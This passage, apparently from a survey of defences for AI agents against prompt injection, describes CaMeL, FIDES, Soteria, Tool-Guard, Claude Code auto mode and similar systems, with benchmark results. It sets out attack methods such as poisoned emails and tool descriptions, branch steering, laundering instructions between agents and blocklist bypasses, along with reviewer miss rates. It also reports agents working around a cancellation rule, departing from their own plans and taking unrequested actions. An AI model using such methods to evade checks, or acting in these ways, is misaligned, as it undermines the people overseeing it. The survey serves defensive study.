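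Some of the variation may come from how testers set up CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks to get reasonable results, as the original CaMeL team had done.

Their study also gives the best evidence on recent models, using AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent assigns professional tasks to four specialist agents. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was smaller but still considerable, at 13.4 points. Better planners seem to cope better with having to write the whole program in advance.

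CaMeL also uses more tokens than most alternatives. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens across the benchmark on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT, two other defences that control an agent's tool calls. These figures, like SecureClaw's completion rate, come from developers of competing defences, who had little reason to tune CaMeL.

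### Hiding only the untrusted data

CaMeL's planner receives no tool results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, which lets the planner work one step at a time and hides only untrusted results from it.

Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If one document is open to Ann, Bob and Carol and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, only Bob and Carol may read a text drawn from both.

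In the invoice case, the planner would see the supplier records but only a variable name in place of the email's text. It could have an isolated model extract the amount into another variable and pass that variable to the payment tool. It could also read the email itself, but everything in its context would then count as untrusted, and the policy would block any payment it proposed afterward.

This matters most for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer would solve it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is data-independent, but creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is not. For tasks like the second, FIDES can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question and show the planner only the answer. An attacker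 can make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may reasonably allow the planner to use it.

In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The next table shows how much work the agents completed without attacks.

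| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Share of tasks that are data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, while the ordinary agent completed 42% under the same policies and the unprotected agent completed 84%. Hiding data therefore recovers some, but far from all, of the work that the policies block. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

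Many of the banking tasks failed because FIDES worked as intended. In several of them, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. A better model would not change that, because the user has told the agent to take its steps from an untrusted document. Hiding data can also lead to hasty decisions. In one task, the user wanted a password changed if any transaction looked suspicious, and the agent changed it because one amount was high, without reading what the payment was for.

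The experiments did not include the yes-or-no questions, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. These questions may matter more for office work where the agent has to sort messages and treat each kind differently.

### Steering an approved plan

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay all of this week's invoices instead of just one. The program now has to loop through the emails and pay each one that the quarantined model identifies as an invoice. An outsider who sends a convincing invoice can then trigger an extra payment without changing the program.

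An attacker can also influence which of several permitted actions the program takes. Suppose the supplier has two accounts on file, and the program pays the second if the email mentions a change of bank. Both account numbers count as trusted because they come from the company's own records, even though the email's content determines which one is paid. Security researchers call this influence an implicit flow. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks implicit flows, so a value chosen because of an untrusted email also counts as untrusted.

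*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead of adding instructions, on agents built on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL with its normal policies and in none against its strict mode. Every other defence in the study let through between 22.2% and 50% of them. But strict mode treats every action that follows a decision based on outside text as suspect, even when the user wanted the agent to make that decision.

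### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a computer screen. Such agents seem a poor fit for a fixed plan because they normally look at the screen after every action. In the adapted system, the planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen and tries to allow for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. As the program runs, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen and gives the coordinates of buttons. A separate check then compares the report with what the planner expected and returns yes or no, which determines the program's next branch.

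The programs become long, averaging 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and 5 tool calls.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked, and a user would need a way to choose the right one. On a single attempt, the system solved 28.4% of the same tasks. The result is still better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen.

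The researchers also tried FIDES on these tasks. It solved a similar share but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

Neither system had policies on data in these tests. Such policies are hard to write for clicks, which is why ceLLMate checks web requests instead. To show what an attacker could do without such policies, the researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model misclassified it as real. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked and went to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker steers the agent into a branch that the plan already contains.

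One safeguard compared the screen with the web page's underlying code, and another used a second model to confirm each click. Versions of the attack got past both. The attacker could still use only actions that the program contained, so a program with no payment step could not have made a payment.

### Plans that pass between agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change either agent's program, but the coordinator included the summary in its written request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user, read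 the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

All three agents followed CaMeL's rules, and the untrusted text became trusted only when it passed between them. This resembles the laundering Louck describes in memory systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any such hierarchy with even one tool that returns untrusted data will have this problem for some user request.

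The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries written instructions to another agent, which must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data as variables, which keep their labels and which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. If the invoice work were split between a reader, a checker and a payer, the account number would reach the payer as a variable still labelled as coming from an email.

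The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that they divided among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents relied on the gap between agents. On AssetOpsBench, the two channels lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

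The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so for that model the test shows only the protection's drawbacks. CaMeL helped GPT-4.1 most, reducing the attack success rate from 36.1% to zero.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A planner must read the tool descriptions before writing a plan. CaMeL and FIDES assume that these descriptions are trustworthy, so an attacker who can edit one can influence the plan. Chu noted that a malicious tool server can do this.

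Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, studied a version of the attack in which the poisoned tool never has to run. Suppose the invoice assistant has a currency converter from an outside supplier. The converter's description could contain an instruction to email the account details to some address before any payment. The assistant might then misuse its own legitimate email tool, even on a task that involves no foreign currency. The researchers tested five existing defences, including Progent and DRIFT, but these only partly reduced the attack. They did not test CaMeL.

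Their own defence, Tool-Guard, checks each tool call before it runs and changes which descriptions the planner can see.

1. The planner proposes a call. At first, it can see every tool.
2. One model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps already approved. Another checks whether details such as the recipient came from the request or from an earlier tool result. Neither model sees the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can't influence them directly.
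3. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool into a separate group. It doesn't assume that this tool is malicious, only that another tool's description may have influenced its use.
4. The planner now plans the next step twice, once for each group, and sees only that group's descriptions. It can answer that no tool in the group is suitable. If both groups produce a usable call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random and checks it in turn.

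In the example, the email with the account details fails the checks, and the email tool moves to its own group. When the planner works with that group, its input no longer includes the converter's description, so nothing prompts it to send the email. It can continue the payment using the other group, and the email tool remains available if the task needs it later.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard cut attack success from 10.3% of tasks to zero. Over five runs on three models, attack success averaged between 0.4% and 1.5%. The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. The most successful used PAIR, the method in which one model keeps rewriting an attack. They succeeded in 2.1% of tasks, compared with 15.5% without a defence.

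In a further test on GPT-4o, Tool-Guard's two checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed only 55.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.2% when Tool-Guard also grouped the tools. The checks therefore provide most of the security, and the grouping lets the agent continue after a refusal. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

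Tool-Guard would not protect the invoice assistant from a false account number. Its second check accepts details that appeared in an earlier tool result, and the outsider's number appears in the email the mailbox tool returned. A company worried about both kinds of attack would also need a rule on data.

### Labels and policies

Someone has to decide which data to trust. In the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If the company marks its supplier records as trusted but a supplier can edit its own entry through a web form, FIDES will let a false account number through.

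CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's request, so they share TMA-NM's weakness when an employee pastes in an outsider's text.

Accurate labels still don't block every leak. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places where outsiders could read it. But an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secret. The researchers accept this because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read confidential data. Tallam and Miller describe a similar leak in CaMeL, where a program can reveal a secret number by contacting a website that many times, since the website's log records each contact.

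The policies also take work, because CaMeL needs one for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest light checks for harmless reads and full checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers, but they haven't measured how this would affect CaMeL's results.

There is less evidence about data policies than about fixed plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, partly because their choice of policies would have determined the results. Foerster and colleagues also left them out. These two studies therefore show the drawbacks of preventing hijacked steps, but not those of preventing corrupted values too.

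Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so an agent may do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the whole program against rules about the order of actions before any of it runs.

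## Can a plan be checked against written rules before it runs?

Suppose the company's accounting manual says that the assistant must look up a supplier before paying it and must file a receipt after every payment. Software can check each tool call just before it runs, as CaMeL does with its policies, or check the whole plan before any call runs. A check on each call can refuse a payment if the lookup hasn't happened, but it can't verify at that point that the assistant will file the receipt afterwards. A check on the whole plan can detect that the filing step is missing before any payment is made.

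### Turning a policy into rules

A precondition states what must be true before a tool runs, and a postcondition states what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool's precondition might be that the amount is above zero, and its postcondition that it returns a confirmation number. Together they form the tool's contract, which covers one call at a time.

Other rules concern a sequence of calls. A rule can require a certain order, such as a supplier lookup before each payment. It can also restrict where a value comes from, such as requiring that the account number in a payment come from that lookup. The second rule would stop a payment to the outsider's account, provided the supplier records were correct.

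He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as logical formulas about the agent's tool calls. One of their examples comes from an airline, whose agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it:

∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c′* : NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

In words, for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call *c′* that checked the same reservation for flown flights and returned true. A result of true means that the passenger has flown none of the flights. If the rule didn't require both calls to concern the same reservation, the agent could check one and cancel another. The agent could also cancel after learning that the passenger had already flown if the rule didn't require the check to return true.

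### How Soteria rejects a bad plan

Soteria needs rules before it can check plans, so a language model drafts contracts and formulas from the organisation's policy document and tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add what is missing. They do this once for each field of work, such as airline bookings.

When a task arrives, a planner model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan lists the tool calls and the conditions that decide which step comes next. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the planner's first attempt has three steps:

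1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. Cancel it if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse.

The plan looks reasonable, but it does not check whether any flights have already been flown. The airline's booking software would not catch this, because it carries out any cancellation the agent requests.

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about code, along with three statements to prove. The first is that every tool call will meet its precondition, given what the earlier steps have established.

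The second is that the plan can't get stuck. Every step must be reachable, and at every branch at least one condition must hold. The cancellation plan passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "under 24" and "over 24", the plan would have had no next step for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

The third proof must show that every possible path through the plan obeys every policy rule. Dafny uses an imaginary log of the calls made along each path. In the example, the log for one path contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the formula is false and the proof fails.

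Soteria therefore rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools. It sends the planner the rule that failed, the planner revises the plan, and Soteria checks it again. In the corrected plan, the check for flown flights comes straight after the lookup. The main experiments allowed eight retries. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one that came closest and gives the agent a warning about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

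Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria stores standard procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund, as verified sub-plans. The planner can use each one like a single tool with its own contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit when the planner had sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### Watching the plan as it runs

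A verified plan doesn't control the model that carries it out. In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the model receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it can still call any tool. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that checks each proposed call by adding it to the record of earlier calls and testing whether the longer record would break a rule.

If the model tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether any flights have already been flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The model can then run the check and retry. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If they don't match, it stops the task, because the proofs relied on that postcondition. At the end of the task, it looks for required steps the agent hasn't completed, such as reading back a file it wrote.

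A stricter mode permits only the calls that come next in the plan. If the customer also asks about a second reservation during the cancellation, the strict mode would block the lookup, while the ordinary monitor would allow it because no rule forbids it.

### What the tests showed

The tests covered 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and command lines. Each task was run on four models, with Soteria, with no protection, and with each of three systems that check calls as they come. Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, was 100% with Soteria for every model on every benchmark. No other set-up exceeded 93% on any benchmark.

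A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. By this measure, Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, and its success rate was 1.7 times as high on average. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models:

| Benchmark | Finished, no protection | Finished without breaking a rule, no protection | Finished without breaking a rule, best alternative | Soteria |
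|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In retail, most of the improvement came from having a plan at all. Without one, Opus often collected the right information and then handed the customer to a human. When a task required changing an order, Opus made the change only 57% of the time, compared with 100% with Soteria. On Toolathlon, whether Soteria helps depends on how much the rules matter. Opus finished fewer tasks with Soteria, but it broke rules in most of the tasks it finished without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also finished fewer tasks, 9.3% with Soteria compared with 16.3% without it.

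Conformance here means following 98 rules that people had validated. The monitor enforces the same rules that determine the score, so the design should produce a result at or near 100%. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The figure shows that the software works as intended, but the rules could still miss something the airline or shop would want.

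The tests also had no attacker. All three benchmarks consist of ordinary tasks, and the paper describes no planted instructions, so the results are evidence only that Soteria prevents an agent's own mistakes. A rule that account numbers must come from the supplier records should stop the outsider's email too, but the experiments did not test any such attack.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, to see what each contributed.

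| Version | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Plan checked in advance | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Checking the plan in advance made little difference on its own, and the monitor made the most difference. But the experiment never tested the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much of the monitor's effect depends on the plan telling the agent what to do after a refusal.

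Some of Soteria's advantage in task success may also be chance. Over five repeat runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of the airline tasks and AgentSpec, one of the alternatives, on 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Soteria's conformance was still 100% in every run, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

### Checking one call at a time

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. For the invoice assistant, the event could be a payment, the condition an amount over $1,000, and the response a request for the employee's confirmation. A response can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. The language's developers applied it to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

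In the Soteria study, He and colleagues translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, and AgentSpec's conformance ranged from 46.5% to 93%. AgentSpec's developers might have translated the rules better. The 93% figure came from a run in which the agent finished only one of 43 tasks. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so conformance, like attack success, is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agent completed.

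*Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools and checks each call against rules that allow or forbid it. A developer can write general rules, and a model can add narrower ones for each request. If the employee asks the assistant to pay one supplier, for example, the model could forbid payments to everyone else. During the task, a model also decides whether to change the rules based on a tool's result.

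*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that, with this flexibility, hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules. For instance, an email saying that the supplier has changed banks could cause the model to permit the new account. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, even though Progent includes tools that check for type errors and overlapping conditions.

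*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which keeps the rules separate from the agent. Each agent has a signed digital document, the passport, that lists what it may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Before every tool call, ordinary software checks that the passport is valid, that it covers this kind of action, and that the details are within its limits. It refuses the call if any check fails or if no policy exists for the action. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

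The design's best-known result comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending them money. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The two groups of attackers were comparable but not the same. More importantly, the restrictive policy didn't allow the agent to pay anyone, as Uchibeke (2026) later explained in *APort Vault*. The result therefore shows that the software enforced a complete ban, but not that it could tell good payments from bad ones.

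*APort Vault* provides better evidence on that question. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. At three of the contest's levels, the policy allowed payments to some recipients but not others. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a successful payment.

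Even without protection, the models paid forbidden recipients in only about 0.2% of runs, and half of those cases came from two of the 790 contest sessions that supplied the attacks. The attacks were replayed unchanged, so nobody could adapt them to a particular model. Uchibeke limits the claim to payments in a simulated bank under a correctly configured policy. He works for APort Technologies, the company behind the passport, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

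In the replay, at the level with the most conditions, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, nearly always to the one approved recipient. The check allowed these payments because the passport permitted them. Uchibeke does not judge whether they were legitimate. In the invoice case, someone could persuade the assistant to pay a real supplier for work the supplier never did, and the check would allow the payment if it was under the limit.

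The passport also works only if the agent's software calls the check before every action and nobody steals the signing keys. If an attacker takes over the software that runs the agent, the check offers no protection.

### What checking the whole plan adds

A company can check each call made by almost any agent, even one that chooses every step from what it has just read. Checking the plan first takes more work, but it covers duties that come after an action, such as filing the receipt. It also finds plans that would be blocked partway through, before the agent has changed anything. For example, if the assistant marks an invoice as paid and the software then blocks the payment, the accounts are wrong. Checking the whole plan can rule out that order of steps at the start.

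In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often every tool call in a run was valid, meaning that the tool existed, the arguments fitted and earlier steps had produced what the call needed. GPT-5.4 agents that followed an unchecked plan had the best or joint-best final results on two benchmarks of 200 tasks each, but only 47% and 48% of their runs had no invalid calls. When the system checked the plan first, the share rose to 94% on both benchmarks.

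Anyone who looked only at final results would have missed this, because the agents often recovered from their errors. Recovery may be harder in the real world, where an error halfway through a batch of bank transfers could leave some suppliers paid and others unpaid. The plan checker in this study was itself a language model, so it offered no proof like Soteria's. The study measured whether calls could run, but a call that can run may still break a company's rules.

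The extra planning can be expensive. On the airline tasks, Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, so with Opus it cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 for the unprotected agent. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unprotected agent, which wasted more steps.

### Agents that leave their plans

A proof about a plan doesn't cover what the agent does if it departs from that plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents depart from their plans in a common design, in which a model writes a plan and then works step by step with the plan in its context. They tested three open models on websites, programming tasks and a simulated physical environment. Software compared each plan with the agent's actions and passed a run if all the steps it could check appeared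 in the planned order, even with other actions in between.

The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on programming tasks to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena, a set of website tasks. Runs with longer plans passed less often. On WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59.1% of its plans with four or five steps but 5.4% of those with more than ten.

An agent sometimes has good reason to leave its plan, such as when a web page looks different from what it expected and it finds a better route. The study measured the order of steps, not obedience to safety rules, and larger commercial models may behave differently. But the results explain why Soteria needs its monitor, and why agents with verified plans still broke rules before He and colleagues added it.

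Another solution is to let ordinary software control the order of steps, as CaMeL's interpreter and Soteria's strict mode do. Oota and colleagues built programs that make the agent follow the planned structure, and success rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated environment and from 36% to 44% on programming tasks. Some of these programs could also revise the plan or try several plans and keep the best, so the improvement doesn't come from enforcing the structure alone. Still, enforcing a structure need not make an agent less useful.

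### When the world changes after the check

A condition can be true when the agent checks it and false when the agent acts on it. Suppose the airline's agent confirms that a passenger has flown no part of a reservation, then spends ten minutes discussing refunds while the first flight takes off. If the agent then cancels the reservation, it still satisfies the formula, which requires an earlier check but not a recent one.

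Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks on which such flaws appeared in 12% of agents' runs. Its developers rewrote prompts, watched for changes in the data and merged some checks and actions into single tools, but together these measures only reduced the figure to 8%. A second study found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between when an agent plans a click and when it clicks.

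Merging the check and the action is the most direct remedy. If the airline's cancellation tool itself refuses to cancel reservations with flown flights, the answer can't go out of date before the cancellation. But the airline has to change its booking software to do this, while a monitor can work with tools as they are.

The tools can change too. An agent may check a tool's description when it first connects and then trust that description for every later call. Soteria's proofs rely on similar assumptions about how tools behave. Its monitor would detect a result that violated the postcondition, but only after the tool had run.

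### When the rules are wrong

A rule can also fail because someone wrote it badly. In one unprotected airline run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer's reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The run received full marks because cancellation was the benchmark's correct outcome. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline rules printed in their paper forbids it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that no flight had been flown would satisfy both cancellation rules.

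Their compensation rules have a similar gap. The policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the printed formulas accept either amount in either case. These gaps remained even though the researchers had reviewed the rules by hand and corrected some. Companies that write rules in a hurry will probably leave more gaps.

Rules that list forbidden commands are especially unreliable, because an agent can often achieve the same effect with a different command. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from public code, of which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. One of Soteria's Toolathlon rules is such a list, covering four spellings of a single deletion command. A list of permitted commands is safer because it blocks anything its author left out, but that includes legitimate work the author didn't foresee.

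Every enforcement system in Rashidi's survey assumes that the policy contains no mistakes. None of the 39 papers studied how often access policies contain mistakes, so it is unclear whether bad rules or weak enforcement causes more harm.

Even accurate rules may permit actions that nobody asked for. Another study that Rashidi cites measured how often agents took harmless but unrequested actions across 500 scenarios. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A list of permissions might not stop these actions, because the agent already had the access it needed. A system that allowed only the steps in an approved plan could block them, if the plan didn't include them.

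Some researchers want to avoid writing rules by hand. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Sentry* that Progent needs separate rules for each agent, which makes it hard to maintain as the number of agents grows. Their system learns from records of legitimate runs which sequences of actions are normal and where the details in each call usually come from. For example, if an assistant had always taken account numbers from the supplier records, the system would treat taking one from an email as suspicious.

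On two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, so it lacks the certainty of a fixed rule. An unusual but genuine request can also look much like an attack. When the learned patterns and a list of known values aren't enough to decide a case, Agent-Sentry uses a language model to compare the proposed action with the user's request.

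## Can another model or a person approve each action instead?

Agent-Sentry uses a language model as a last resort. Other systems leave most decisions to a model, because written rules only suit tasks where people can list the permitted actions in advance, such as cancelling a flight. A programming agent may need to run almost any command, and deleting a folder can be the task in one session and a serious mistake in the next. A reviewer can judge these cases by comparing each proposed action with what the user asked for.

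If the reviewer is a model, the text that fools the agent could fool the reviewer too. Designers therefore show the reviewer only some of what the agent has read, which leaves it with less evidence for judging the action.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode in which a second model, the classifier, approves actions in place of the user. New sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in this mode, according to the product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

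Many actions never reach the classifier. The software immediately allows tools that only read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since developers can review those through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for this. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

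Anthropic acknowledges that without tool results, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. In the invoice case, its input would show that the assistant had opened an email and searched the supplier records, but not which one the account number came from, so a payment to the outsider could look exactly like the one the employee requested.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or sending information to a service the user never named. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to clean up old branches of code doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

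When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead.

The classifier also checks tasks that one agent hands to another. The second agent would treat such a task as the user's own request, so the classifier has to check the task at the handover, while it can still detect that an agent wrote it.

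### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's browser agent has a similar reviewer, called the User Alignment Critic, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). A planning model reads web pages and proposes each click or entry, and the Critic, a separate model, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired this design.

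The Critic can approve or veto an action. After a veto, it gives the planner feedback for a new plan. If the planner keeps failing, the Critic can return control to the user. A variant of the Critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it.

In addition to using the Critic, Chrome requires the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before making a purchase or payment or sending a message.

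Google tests these defences with automated attacks, but Parker gives no success rates. Berschadski (2026) tells corporate customers in *Future Mode Part 2* that the Critic instantly vetoes a hijacked action, but gives no figures either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the Critic misses a harmful action or blocks a harmless one.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic has published such figures for auto mode. The classifier first runs a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

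| Test set | What the rate counts | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send out data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine actions, and a sample this small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

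Independent researchers found far more misses on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026, tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target or the acceptable risk open. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because its classifier doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The paper attributes the gap from Anthropic's figures to the deliberately ambiguous requests, so its rates apply to auto mode's weakest area, not to ordinary use.

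*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often whole tasks ended in harm. On 682 programming tasks with a built-in danger, such as leaking a password, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful code, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The comparison is rough because the agent without approval ran in different software. The team also used an OpenAI model as the classifier, ran each task once and was testing a competing system of its own.

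Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research at first, and 7% after Anthropic made changes. In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but the test is weak evidence of the classifier's effect because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it.

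### How repeated checks push reviewers towards leniency

A small error rate per action can become a large one over a whole task. The table shows the chance of wrongly blocking at least one harmless action during a task, assuming errors are independent. It uses the earlier formula for repeated attack attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the chance of wrongly blocking one harmless action and *n* is the number of harmless actions.

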